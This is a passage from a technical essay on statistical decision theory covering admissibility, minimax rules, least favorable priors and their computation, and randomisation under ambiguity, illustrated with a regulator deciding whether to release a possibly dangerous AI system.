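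Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every admissible point is a limit of points that each have a prior with positive weights. For example, a strictness of 0 is the limit of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. With two states, every such limit is admissible, but Che and colleagues give an example with three states in which the limit is dominated.

Hsuan (1979), in *A Stepwise Bayesian Procedure*, showed that the stepwise method yields every admissible estimation rule when there are finitely many states and the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is. Brown (1981), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, used a stepwise algorithm to describe a complete class for most estimation problems with finitely many possible observations.

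### What the theorem leaves open

The complete class theorem gives no reason to prefer one supporting prior to another. A regulator that always permits and one that always restricts can each cite a supporting prior, and neither can use the theorem against the other. The statistician Herbert Robbins made a related complaint in a 1951 review of Wald's book. He wrote that a statistician loses nothing by considering only a complete class, but that even the smallest such class is usually so large that choosing from it requires a further criterion.

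The theorem also does not require anyone to choose a rule by writing down a prior. A practical advantage of doing so, as Rougier points out, is that a rule that minimises average risk under a prior with positive weights is never dominated when there are finitely many states. Other methods can be equally safe. The regulator could discard the dominated profile in its table and pick from the rest by any criterion, and its choice would have a supporting prior even if the regulator never calculated it.

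Someone using a dominated rule has no reason to switch to just any admissible one. Permitting if flagged, at (82, 36), is dominated in the original table. Always permitting, at (100, 0), is admissible, but switching to it would raise the risk in the dangerous state. Rougier observes that statisticians sometimes keep a rule they know is inadmissible because they know of no particular rule that dominates it.

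The theorem applies to a whole decision problem, so its implications can depend on how someone divides up their decisions. Suppose the regulator has no test and restricts a system, which requires *p* to be at least 4/13. It must also decide whether to fund an emergency team. Funding has a loss of 10 in either state, and not funding has a loss of 60 if the system is dangerous and 0 if it is benign. The regulator does not fund the team, which requires *p* to be at most 1/6. Each choice is admissible on its own, but no single prior supports both.

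If the total loss is the sum of the two losses, the combined policy has risks of (70, 40). Funding the team and tossing a fair coin between Permit and Restrict has risks of (65, 30), so it dominates the regulator's policy. A critic could point this out without knowing the probability of danger or attributing one to the regulator.

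## Finding the minimax rule and its least favorable prior

A regulator that declines to state a probability of danger can still choose the rule with the lowest worst-case risk. Suppose first that it has no safety test, so it must choose between Permit, with losses of (100, 0), and Restrict, with losses of (10, 40). Restrict has the lower maximum loss, 40, but randomising between the two can lower the maximum risk further. If the regulator restricts with chance *q*, its risk is 100 − 90*q* if the system is dangerous and 40*q* if it is benign. Raising *q* lowers the first risk and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. They are equal at *q* = 10/13, where the risk is 400/13, or about 30.8.

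The least favorable prior comes from the same table. If the probability of danger is *p*, the lowest average risk is 100*p* when Permit is better and 40 − 30*p* when Restrict is better. This risk rises until *p* reaches the threshold of 4/13, where it peaks, also at 400/13, and then falls. The least favorable prior therefore puts the chance of danger at 4/13, or about 31%.

### The minimax theorem

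Wald's game against Nature, in which a prior is a randomised strategy for Nature, explains why both calculations give 400/13. If the regulator has to announce its rule first, Nature replies with the worst state for that rule, so the regulator should announce a minimax rule. If Nature has to announce its prior first, the regulator replies with a Bayes rule, so Nature should announce a least favorable prior. Write *R*(*s*, *d*) for the risk of rule *d* in state *s*, and *r*(*π*, *d*) for the rule's average risk under the prior *π*. According to the minimax theorem, the order of the announcements makes no difference:

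max over *π* of [min over *d* of *r*(*π*, *d*)] = min over *d* of [max over *s* of *R*(*s*, *d*)].

The number on both sides is the *value* of the game. The left side can never exceed the right because, under any prior, the lowest average risk is at most the average risk of whichever rule the regulator picks, which is at most that rule's highest risk.

Equality requires some conditions. Lecture notes by the mathematician Henrik Hult prove it for finitely many states, provided that the chooser can randomise and losses cannot fall without limit. A least favorable prior then exists. If the risk set also contains its lower-left edge, a minimax rule exists too, and it is a Bayes rule under the least favorable prior. (With infinitely many states, there may be no least favorable prior.)

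The proof resembles the one for admissible rules. For any number *t*, the profiles in which no risk exceeds *t* form a region. With two states, this region is the quarter of the plane below and to the left of the corner (*t*, *t*). When *t* is low enough, no available rule has a profile in the region. As *t* increases, the region first touches the risk set at some level *V*. No rule can keep its highest risk below *V*, so *V* is the minimax value.

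As in the earlier proof, a straight line separates the inside of this region from the risk set, and the line's weights give a prior. The corner (*V*, *V*) has an average of *V* under any prior, and every available rule lies on the line or beyond it, so no rule has an average risk below *V* under this prior. Nature can therefore force an average of *V*, but no more, because the left side of the equation never exceeds the right.

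### Testing a proposed answer

The theorem guarantees that a least favorable prior exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. One approach is to guess a prior, work out a Bayes rule for it, and check whether the rule's risk ever exceeds its average risk under that prior. If it never does, the rule is minimax and the prior is least favorable. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) takes this result from a standard textbook by Erich Lehmann and George Casella.

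The proof is short. Let *V* be the rule's average risk under the prior.

- Any other rule has a highest risk at least as high as its average under this prior, and that average is at least *V*, because the proposed rule is a Bayes rule. The proposed rule's own highest risk is at most *V*, so it is minimax.
- Under any other prior, the best available rule does at least as well as the proposed one, whose average is at most *V* because its risk is at most *V* in every state. No other prior can therefore force an average above *V*, so the proposed prior is least favorable.

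This argument holds even if there are infinitely many states and the chooser cannot randomise. A Bayes rule with the same risk in every state always passes the test, because its average risk equals that shared risk.

We can also use the minimax test when the regulator has a safety test for the system. Restricting if flagged has risks of (28, 4), and always restricting has risks of (10, 40). If the regulator restricts every flagged system and restricts an unflagged one with chance *c*, its risk is 28 − 18*c* when the system is dangerous and 4 + 36*c* when it is benign. Both equal 20 when *c* = 4/9. This rule is a mixture of two neighbouring corners of the risk set, which we have already seen is a Bayes rule only if *p* = 2/3. Its risk is the same in both states, so it passes the minimax test. The least favorable prior therefore puts the chance of danger at 2/3.

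Access to the safety test lowers the worst-case risk from about 30.8 to 20. It also moves the least favorable prior from 4/13 to 2/3, although the system is no more dangerous. The old prior is now fairly favorable to the regulator. Under it, restricting if flagged has an average risk of only about 11.4, because the test resolves much of the doubt.

Knowing the least favorable prior is not enough to identify the minimax rule. At *p* = 2/3, always restricting is also a Bayes rule, with an average risk of 20, but its risk in the benign state is 40. Among the Bayes rules under the least favorable prior, the chooser has to find one whose highest risk is no higher than its average risk. Fujiki and Tanaka (2026), in *Robust multi-hypothesis quantum-state discrimination under unknown common unitary perturbations*, prove that when there are finitely many states, the risk of such a rule equals the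 value in every state with positive weight under that prior. If the risk were lower in one of those states, it would have to be above the value in another to keep the average at the value, and the rule would not be minimax. In states with zero weight, the risk can be lower than the value.

### When many priors support the minimax rule

Now suppose that the regulator has no safety test and that the loss from restricting a benign system is 8 instead of 40, so Restrict's losses are (10, 8). Randomising no longer helps, because Restrict's highest loss is 10 and any chance of permitting the system would raise the risk in the dangerous state above 10. The minimax rule is therefore to restrict, and the value is 10.

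The lowest average risk is now the smaller of 100*p* and 8 + 2*p*. Restrict is the better action once *p* is above 4/49, or about 8%, but its average risk keeps rising with *p* and reaches its maximum of 10 at *p* = 1. The only least favorable prior is therefore certainty that the system is dangerous.

Restricting has the lowest average risk for anyone who puts the chance of danger anywhere from 4/49 to 1. The least favorable prior is the top of that range, so a critic who took it for the regulator's implicit odds would wrongly conclude that restricting makes sense only for someone certain of danger.

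On a graph, the risk set is the line segment from (100, 0) to Restrict's profile at (10, 8). Many lines pass through (10, 8) with the whole segment on one side, and each corresponds to a supporting prior. The line for a least favorable prior must also have the region where neither risk exceeds 10 on its other side. Because (10, 8) lies on the vertical edge of that region, the line must be vertical, which means the prior puts all its weight on the dangerous state.

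This example also shows that a minimax rule can fail the test when it is paired with a prior that is not least favorable. At *p* = 1/2, Restrict is a Bayes rule with an average risk of 9, but its risk in the dangerous state is 10, so the pair fails even though Restrict is minimax. A failure shows only that the prior is not least favorable or that the rule is not minimax.

Where the minimax theorem applies, every least favorable prior supports every minimax rule, but a supporting prior is not least favorable if the rule's average risk under it is below the value. The two kinds of prior coincided in the regulator's original problem because its minimax rule was a mixture with only one supporting prior. They also coincided in the umbrella problem because always carrying has the same risk in both states, which makes all of its supporting priors least favorable.

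The least favorable prior also depends on whether the chooser measures the worst case by loss or by regret. In the cheap-restriction problem, the regrets are (90, 0) for Permit and (0, 8) for Restrict. Converting losses to regrets subtracts the same amount from both actions in each state, so it cannot change which action is better under any prior, and Restrict's supporting priors still run from 4/49 to 1. But a regulator that minimises its highest regret would restrict with chance 45/49 instead of always, and its least favorable prior would be 4/49, at the opposite end of that range from the prior for a regulator that minimises its highest loss. To find the odds that a choice requires, a critic should calculate all the priors that support it rather than rely on the least favorable one.

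### Estimating a failure rate

The test is especially useful when there are too many states to list. Suppose the regulator runs a system through *n* independent trials, counts *X* failures and has to estimate the failure rate *θ*. The state is *θ*, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate.

Beta distributions are convenient priors for a problem like this. Each has two positive parameters, *a* and *b*. If both are 1, the distribution is uniform, and if they are equal and larger, it is concentrated around one half. The Bayes estimate under a Beta prior is (*X* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), as if the regulator had seen *a* extra failures and *b* extra successes. Its risk is

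*R*(*θ*) = [*a*² + (*n* − 2*a*(*a* + *b*))*θ* + ((*a* + *b*)² − *n*)*θ*²] / (*n* + *a* + *b*)².

The risk is the same for every *θ* if the coefficients of *θ* and *θ*² are both zero. This requires (*a* + *b*)² = *n* and 2*a*(*a* + *b*) = *n*, so *a* and *b* must both be √*n*/2. The estimate is then

(*X* + √*n*/2) / (*n* + √*n*),

and its risk is 1/(4(1 + √*n*)²) at every failure rate. A Bayes rule with constant risk passes the test, so this estimate is minimax and the Beta prior with both parameters equal to √*n*/2 is least favorable. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* uses the same technique to estimate how common a gene variant is, adjusting the parameters of a prior until the risk is constant.

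With 100 trials, both parameters are 5 and the minimax estimate is (*X* + 5)/110. Most people would instead use the sample proportion, *X*/100, whose risk is *θ*(1 − *θ*)/100.

| True failure rate | Risk of the sample proportion | Risk of the minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 30% | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 10% | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 1% | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The minimax estimate's maximum risk is about 17% lower than the sample proportion's, but its risk is lower only if the true rate is between about 29% and 71%. At a true rate of 1%, its risk is about 21 times that of the sample proportion. A regulator using this estimate who saw no failures in 100 trials would have to put the failure rate at 4.5%. Someone with good reason to think failures were rare would not want this estimate, even though it is admissible and has the lowest maximum risk.

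The least favorable prior depends on the planned number of trials and the loss function, neither of which has anything to do with how often the system fails. If the regulator planned 10,000 trials instead of 100, both parameters would be 50, and the prior would be much more tightly concentrated around one half. If the regulator divided the squared error by *θ*(1 − *θ*), so that a given error counted for more when *θ* was near 0 or 1, the sample proportion would have a constant risk of 1/*n*. It is also the Bayes estimate for that loss under a uniform prior, so it would be minimax and the uniform prior would be least favorable.

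Even with the loss and the number of trials *n* fixed, the least favorable prior is not unique. With squared error, the Bayes estimate depends only on the prior averages of *θ*, *θ*², …, *θ*ⁿ⁺¹, so any two priors with the same averages give the same estimate. For a single trial, one least favorable prior is the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, which spreads its weight over every rate between 0 and 1. Another puts half its weight on a rate of about 14.6% and half on about 85.4%. Under both, the Bayes estimate is 3/4 after a failure and 1/4 after a success.

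### A mean confined to an interval

A least favorable prior can give zero probability to most of the states that the chooser considers possible. Suppose someone measures a quantity *θ* once, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and knows that *θ* is between −*m* and *m*. The loss is again the squared error. George Casella and William Strawderman showed in 1981 that if *m* is below a constant, the least favorable prior puts half its probability on each end of the interval. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) gives the constant as about 1.0567.

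After a measurement of *y*, the candidate estimate is *m* tanh(*my*), an S-shaped curve that stays between −*m* and *m*. On a short interval, its risk is highest at the two ends, so it passes the test. On a longer one, its risk is higher in the middle than at the ends, and Nature can do better by moving some weight inwards. Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, note that an interval of any length has exactly one least favorable prior, which puts all its weight on finitely many points. No general formula gives those points, so for longer intervals people have to find them numerically.

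### Solving larger tables by linear programming

If the states and rules are finite in number, a computer can find the minimax rule and a least favorable prior together. The method is linear programming, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. Number the non-randomised rules 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *R*(*s*, *i*) be the risk of rule *i* in state *s*. The chooser looks for chances *xᵢ* and the lowest possible ceiling *v*:

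minimise *v*, subject to Σᵢ *xᵢR*(*s*, *i*) ≤ *v* for every state *s*, with every *xᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σᵢ *xᵢ* = 1.

Every linear program has a companion called its dual, with one variable for each limit in the original. Here the dual has a variable *wₛ* for each state, along with a floor *u*:

maximise *u*, subject to Σₛ *wₛR*(*s*, *i*) ≥ *u* for every rule *i*, with every *wₛ* ≥ 0 and Σₛ *wₛ* = 1.

The dual variables *wₛ* form a prior. For a given prior, the highest possible floor is the lowest average risk of any rule. The dual maximizes this floor over all priors, so its solution is a least favorable prior. The two programs have the same optimal value, which restates the minimax theorem. Standard software reports the dual variables along with the solution.

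Each state's dual variable also gives the rate at which the ceiling would fall if that state's limit were loosened slightly. In the cheap-restriction problem, Restrict's risk of 8 in the benign state is already below the ceiling of 10. Loosening that limit would not lower the ceiling, so the benign state gets zero weight.

There is no need to list every rule. The regulator can choose a chance of restricting after each test result, and a safety test with ten grades then requires ten chances instead of 1,024. With the original test, let *a* be the chance of restricting a flagged system and *c* the chance of restricting an unflagged one. The limits are

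100 − 72*a* − 18*c* ≤ *v* if the system is dangerous, and

4*a* + 36*c* ≤ *v* if it is benign.

The solution is *a* = 1, *c* = 4/9 and *v* = 20, as before. The dual variables are 2/3 for the dangerous state and 1/3 for the benign one, and we can use them to prove that no rule does better. If we multiply each limit by its dual variable and add the results, *c* cancels and we get (200 − 140*a*)/3 ≤ *v*. Since *a* is at most 1, *v* is at least 20.

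### Approximating the answer step by step

Linear programs become slow when there are very many rules or states. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues propose approximating the minimax rule with a method called multiplicative weights, which computer scientists already used to solve games. Their main version puts the weights on rules. Putting them on states, as Montiel Olea and Zubova do, shows more directly where the prior comes from:

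1. Give every state an equal weight and treat the weights as a prior.
2. Find a Bayes rule for that prior.
3. Multiply each state's weight by e raised to the power *ηR*, where *R* is the rule's risk in that state and *η* is a small step size. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Return to step 2 with the new prior. At the end, average all the priors, and mix all the rules in equal shares.

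A state gains weight when the current rule does badly in it, so later rules are chosen with more emphasis on that state. Suppose the regulator has its safety test and uses a step size of 0.01. It starts with a 50% chance of danger, and the best rule is then to restrict a system only if the test flags it. That rule has a risk of 28 in the dangerous state and 4 in the benign one, so the odds of danger go up by a factor of e^0.24, or about 1.27. After three rounds, the probability of danger is above 2/3 and the best rule is to restrict every system. This rule has a higher risk in the benign state than in the dangerous one, so the probability of danger falls again.

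Over the first 20 rounds, the regulator uses restrict-if-flagged 12 times and always-restrict 8 times. Mixing the two rules in those proportions gives risks of 20.8 and 18.4. The average of the 20 priors puts the chance of danger at 64.6%, and the lowest average risk under that prior is about 19.5. The value of the game must lie between 19.5 and 20.8, because it is at least the lowest average risk under any prior and at most the highest risk of any rule.

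The run can stop once the gap between these two bounds is no more than *ε*, because the mixed rule's highest risk is then within *ε* of the minimum and the averaged prior is within *ε* of least favorable. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend checking this gap during the run. They prove that 2*M*² ln(*N*)/*ε*² rounds are always enough for their version, where *M* is an upper limit on the risks and *N* is the number of rules that carry weights. A similar guarantee holds with weights on states. For the regulator's two states, with *M* = 100 and *ε* = 1, the formula gives nearly 14,000 rounds. In the run above, which uses a larger step than the guarantee assumes, the gap is below 1 by round 29.

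They tried their version on the problem of a policymaker deciding whether to adopt a policy after an experiment in a different population, where the effect might differ. The lowest possible maximum regret was already known to be 1. They gave the program 500 simple rules, each of which adopts the policy if the estimated effect is above some threshold. After 7,953 rounds, which took about 30 seconds on a personal computer, the program estimated the lowest possible maximum regret at 1.0033.

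### Numerical results from 2025 and 2026

A related method, fictitious play, can handle far more rules. Each player in turn makes the best reply to the average of the other's past choices. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, used it to choose between two treatments after a trial with 300 patients on each. Even after they used symmetry to shorten the list, about 10^13,636 non-randomised rules remained. The program can avoid evaluating them one by one because Bayes' theorem gives the best treatment for each possible trial result separately. After 2,000 rounds and 51 minutes, it had a rule whose maximum regret matched the known exact value of 0.00694. The method gives the gap between upper and lower bounds in every round, but Guggenberger and Huang give no general limit on how many rounds it will need.

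Theory can also narrow the search for the prior. For a trial meant to find the best of *J* treatments, *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) proves that some least favorable prior puts all its weight on at most *J* states. With two treatments, there is more than one least favorable prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows that, for a given sample size, they all put their weight on states in which the two treatments' average outcomes differ by the same amount. This makes sense for an opponent trying to cause regret, because a larger difference would be easier for the trial to detect and a smaller one would make a mistake less serious.

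Some of this work has found that common methods have a much higher maximum risk than the minimax rule. In *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments*, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) study experiments with success-or-failure outcomes, and optimise both how to assign participants to treatment and how to estimate its average effect. They reduce the problem to three unknowns, the numbers of participants the treatment would help, harm or leave unaffected, which makes it practical to compute a least favorable prior for up to a few hundred participants. The minimax procedure assigns each participant by a fair coin toss and shrinks the usual estimate towards zero. The standard procedure treats a random half and compares the two groups' averages, and with 100 participants its maximum risk is about 40% higher. Neither procedure dominates the other, and the minimax one becomes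 less competitive as the true effect gets larger.

Fujiki and Tanaka studied how an observer can identify which of several quantum states a device has prepared after an unknown disturbance has altered all of them in the same way. They computed a least favorable prior over 31 possible disturbances using semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming in which the unknowns are matrices. In an example with three quantum states, a measurement designed for no disturbance identified the state correctly 96% of the time when there was none, but only 47% in the worst case. The best measurement under a uniform prior had a worst-case success rate of 79%, and the minimax measurement raised this to 86%.

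The least favorable prior in that example was far from uniform. It gave substantial weight to several moderate disturbances and to some of the largest. Fujiki and Tanaka treat it as a diagnostic tool, since it identifies the conditions that limit how well any measurement can perform.

Montiel Olea and Zubova compared their approximately minimax estimate of the mean confined to an interval with the best estimate that just multiplies the measurement by a fixed number. For values of *m* from 1 to 4, their estimate lowered the highest risk by 6% to almost 18%. Earlier theory implies that no estimate could lower it by more than 20%. The largest improvement took about 45 seconds to compute, but at *m* = 3 the computation took about 2.3 million rounds and two hours. With a limit of five minutes, they could not confirm any improvement once *m* was much above 3.

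They also prove that their computed prior approaches the true least favorable one as the tolerance shrinks. This needs a separate proof because the gap can be small even when the prior is far from right. In the cheap-restriction problem, a 50% chance of danger gives a lowest average risk of 9, which is 1 below the value. A program with a tolerance of 1 could therefore stop with exactly the right rule, Restrict, but report even odds of danger, although the only least favorable prior is certainty of danger.

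## Checking whether the chooser can randomise

Suppose the regulator has no safety test but has a third action, License, which allows release under close supervision. Supervision is expensive and only partly effective, so License has a loss of 38 in either state.

| Action | Loss if dangerous | Loss if benign | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict | 10 | 40 | 40 |
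| License | 38 | 38 | 38 |

A regulator that cannot randomise and wants the lowest maximum loss will choose License. Neither of the other actions dominates it, because Permit is worse in the dangerous state and Restrict is worse in the benign one. License has an average loss of 38 whatever the chance of danger, *p*. Permit's average loss is 100*p*, so License does at least as well as Permit only if *p* is at least 0.38. Restrict's is 40 − 30*p*, so License does at least as well as Restrict only if *p* is at most 1/15, or about 7%. No probability meets both conditions, so the choice does not imply any odds.

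A critic could easily miss that no prior supports License. A critic who asked why the regulator didn't permit the system would infer a chance of danger of 38% or more, while one who asked why it didn't restrict the system would infer 7% or less. Each inference follows correctly from two rows of the table, but no probability satisfies both. The problem remains if the regulator minimises its highest regret. License's highest regret is 38, against 90 for Permit and 40 for Restrict, so the regulator would still choose License without a supporting prior.

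If the regulator can randomise, a mixture of Restrict and Permit dominates License. Restricting with chance 10/13 and permitting otherwise, which was the minimax rule before License was available, has a risk of about 30.8 in both states, less than License has in either. Any chance of restricting between about 69% and 95% also gives a lower risk than License in both states. On the graph, License lies above the line from Permit to Restrict, and that line belongs to the risk set only if the regulator can randomise.

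Without lotteries, the theorem's guarantee of a supporting prior fails only for certain intermediate actions. If License had a loss of 30 in both states, it would be minimax with or without lotteries, and any prior from 30% to 33% would support it. If its loss were between 30.8 and 40, it would be minimax without lotteries but no prior would support it. Permit and Restrict would then keep the supporting priors they had before License was available. When a chooser cannot randomise, an observer should therefore compare the chosen action with every alternative and check whether any value of *p* supports it.

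### Kuzmics's argument

*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) applies Wald's theorem to uncertainty that people cannot express as probabilities. Kuzmics calls someone who follows Wald's approach a "Waldian". A Waldian may have preferences that violate expected utility theory, but always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even when using the minimax rule.

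The argument has five steps when there are finitely many states:

1. When the chances are known, the chooser ranks options by expected loss.
2. The chooser can use any mixture of the available actions, and will carry out whichever action the lottery selects.
3. The chooser values a mixture state by state, working out its expected loss if the system is dangerous and then if it is benign. The mixture therefore has a risk profile like any other rule.
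4. The chooser never picks a rule if another available rule is better in every state.
5. If a rule has no supporting prior, some mixture is better than it in every state. The chooser therefore never picks such a rule.

Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, trace the fifth step to a lemma that David Pearce proved for games in 1984, and note that related results go back to Wald's theorem. The argument does not depend on how much the chooser dislikes unknown chances, so it covers most of the models economists use for *ambiguity aversion*, the tendency to prefer known chances to unknown ones.

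The License example shows that preferences can violate the theory even when choices do not. A minimax regulator offered only License and Permit takes License, which requires *p* to be at least 0.38. Offered only License and Restrict, it again takes License, which requires *p* to be at most 1/15, so no single prior fits both preferences. Offered all three actions and a lottery, it picks the 10/13 mixture, which only a prior of 4/13 supports. Each choice has a supporting prior, but that prior changes with the options on offer, so a critic cannot apply the odds from one decision to another.

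### Before or after the coin lands

The third step, valuing a mixture state by state, goes back to 1961. Daniel Ellsberg had argued that many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one whose proportions they did not know. Howard Raiffa replied that they could choose a colour by tossing a coin, giving them an even chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn contained.

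Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out that Raiffa valued the toss separately for each colour the ball might be. One could just as naturally value it separately for heads and for tails. Either result leaves the person with a bet on the unknown urn, so the coin has not removed the uncertainty.

The two methods lead the regulator to different choices. If it assesses the worst case after the coin has landed, the worst-case loss is 40 when the coin selects Restrict and 100 when it selects Permit. The average is 10/13 × 40 + 3/13 × 100, or about 53.8, which is higher than License's 38. No other lottery does better than License, because every action has a worst-case loss of at least 38. This regulator therefore chooses License, and no prior supports that choice.

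The hedge works only if the state is the same however the coin lands. Then, if the system is dangerous, the low loss from Restrict partly offsets the high loss from Permit. Someone who assesses the worst case after the toss pairs Restrict with the benign state and Permit with the dangerous one, as though the state could depend on the toss. In Wald's framework the state is fixed before the choice, which favours the state-by-state method. Saito notes that assessing the worst case after the toss makes more sense to someone who thinks the ball's colour is settled after the toss. Whether an AI system is dangerous could similarly depend on what people do with it after its release.

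Saito's model allows views in between. It gives weight *δ* to the state-by-state value and 1 − *δ* to the value after the coin has landed. The weight *δ* measures how far the chooser believes randomising removes the uncertainty. For the regulator, the lottery's value is 30.8*δ* + 53.8(1 − *δ*), which is below 38 only if *δ* is above about 0.69.

Raiffa's argument also assumes that people will stick to the result of the toss. Suppose the regulator values the lottery state by state and tosses the coin, but then reconsiders. It now compares License's worst case of 38 with the worst case of the option the coin picked, which is either 40 or 100. It would therefore prefer to switch to License whichever way the coin landed.

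*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) develops a theory in which tossing a coin to choose between options can make matters worse. Suppose someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing can bet either that it will be at least 20°C in Athens or that it will be at least 20°C in Beijing. If they toss a coin to choose, they still end up with a bet whose chances they don't know, and beforehand they have to think about the weather in two cities instead of one. In the model, a person can narrow down the probabilities they consider possible, but this takes effort, and it is easier when fewer unknown events matter. Such a person avoids randomising before the state is realised, but may still value randomising afterwards because it evens out the results across states.

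### Whether people use the hedge

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether people would use Raiffa's coin if someone explained it to them. The subjects, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each placed one bet to win $10. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. They could bet on white, green or yellow. No prior supports a bet on white, because either green or yellow must have a chance of at least 50%. Tossing a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins half the time whatever the second box contains, so it dominates betting on white.

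Some groups had the coin as a fourth option. A student monitor would toss it after drawing the balls, and the experimenters would place the bet accordingly, so subjects could not back out. Some groups also watched short videos before betting. One video showed how to calculate the coin's chance of winning for each colour of ball, as Raiffa did. Another showed that after either heads or tails, the chance of winning would be unknown. Neither video recommended a bet. Groups that saw videos but did not have the coin option were also told that they could imagine tossing a coin.

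| Videos shown | Bet on white, no coin option | Bet on white, coin option | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Raiffa's reasoning | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| The opposing reasoning | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The percentages come from 364 choices. Without a video, having the coin option made no significant difference to how many people bet on white. After both videos, 58% bet on white if they had to imagine the coin, compared with 23% if the experimenters would toss a real one. That difference is statistically significant, although Kuzmics and colleagues thought of the test only after seeing the data. The rise from 45% to 58% among those without the coin option could be due to chance.

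They suggest that up to 35% of subjects wanted the hedge but could not create it and commit to it by themselves. On that reading, the lottery has to be an option that somebody else will carry out, and a chooser's ability in principle to toss a coin is not enough. Another 23% bet on white even with the coin available and both arguments explained. These subjects violated the fourth step of Kuzmics's argument, so the theorem implies nothing about their odds.

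An experiment can also provide the hedge unintentionally. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, offered more than 400 people a choice between winning €10 on a bag with a known mix of chips and €10.20 on a bag with an unknown mix. When people made only one choice, about half gave up the extra 20 cents to avoid the unknown bag. When they made several choices and a die decided which one would count, only 25% to 29% consistently did so. Like Raiffa's coin, the die gives anyone who chooses the unknown bag for both red and blue an even chance of winning, whatever the bag contains.

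The drop was similar whether the die was rolled before or after the chips were drawn. If people had taken the worst case after the die landed, an early roll should have given them no hedge. Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2019), in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom*, also found that timing seemed not to matter, which counts against theories in which hedging depends entirely on timing. But few of their subjects hedged, even though the opportunity was fairly obvious. In a follow-up, Baillon and colleagues found no sign that people randomised in their heads.

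Observations can replace the coin too. In Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, 27 students faced the same two boxes and had to say in advance how they would bet after seeing each possible pair of balls drawn from the unknown one, with the first ball put back before the second draw. Someone who would bet on white after both green–yellow and yellow–green could do better by betting on green after one order and yellow after the other. The two orders are equally likely whatever the box contains, so this plan wins half the time after a mixed pair, against 49% for white.

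Even so, 18 of the 27 chose dominated rules, and 17 of those bet on white after both mixed pairs. Of these 17, 15 said they would also have bet on white without seeing any balls. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that both choices had the same motive, and that the standard models of ambiguity aversion, which rule out dominated choices, probably explain neither. With only 27 subjects, the true share choosing dominated rules could be anywhere from 46% to 83%. The problem is also harder than Ellsberg's, so some subjects may have missed the better rule. Either explanation makes it harder to infer odds from a cautious choice, because the chooser may not be a Waldian.

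### When prices replace the coin

The same hedge is more practical in financial markets. Economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why many people stay out of the stock market. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that this explanation fails if traders can use limit orders, which fix in advance how much to buy or sell at each price.

Suppose a trader can buy or sell up to one unit of an asset that will be worth either 1 or −1. The trader thinks the probability of the higher value could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and judges each trade by its lowest expected profit across that range. Once the price is known, this trader will refuse to trade at any price between −0.5 and 0.5. No single prior explains all those refusals, because a risk-neutral trader with a prior would be indifferent at only one price.

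Now suppose the trader must place an order before seeing the price, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and reveals nothing about the asset's value. One possible order is to buy one unit below −0.5, sell one above 0.5 and stay out in between. Another is to buy one unit below 0 and sell one above 0. The second order adds purchases at an average price of −0.25 and sales at an average of 0.25. An extra purchase and an extra sale are equally likely, so the asset's value cancels out on average. The second order's expected profit is therefore 0.125 higher whether the asset turns out to be worth 1 or −1, which means it dominates the first.

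Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version in which the trader may also be unsure how prices relate to final values. It requires either that no single price has positive probability or that the trader is not risk-seeking. Any limit order the trader would choose according to one of the standard models of ambiguity aversion is then also best under some prior. If the trader started with a set of reasonable priors, that prior need not be more extreme than those in the set.

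The trader must still place the order before seeing the price and then not cancel it. In many of these models, a trader who reconsidered after seeing the price would want to cancel, so the order is useful partly because it prevents that.

A regulator can get the same advantage by committing to a response to each test result. With the original safety test, the rule of restricting the system only if it is flagged has risks of (28, 4), which are lower than License's in both states, and it requires no coin. The regulator could even use evidence unrelated to danger as a lottery, for example by announcing that it will decide by the last digits of a number published the next day, provided nobody can predict or manipulate them.

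### Drawing lots for a public decision

Whether a government should use a lottery to decide on the release of an AI system is partly a legal question. American courts can set aside an agency's decision for being arbitrary. Vermeule (2015), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that under genuine uncertainty an agency may have good reason to decide but no reason to prefer any particular decision. He argues that even flipping a coin can then be rational, and that courts should defer to the result. The regulator with the License option has a stronger case for randomising than Vermeule's agency, because its lottery has a lower risk than License in both states.

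American law doesn't generally require minimax reasoning. According to *Thin Rationality Review*, some statutes require a cautious approach, but otherwise an agency facing genuine uncertainty can choose how pessimistic to be. It could therefore adopt a criterion under which a lottery is sometimes the best option, though it might struggle to persuade a court that the lottery itself was reasonable.

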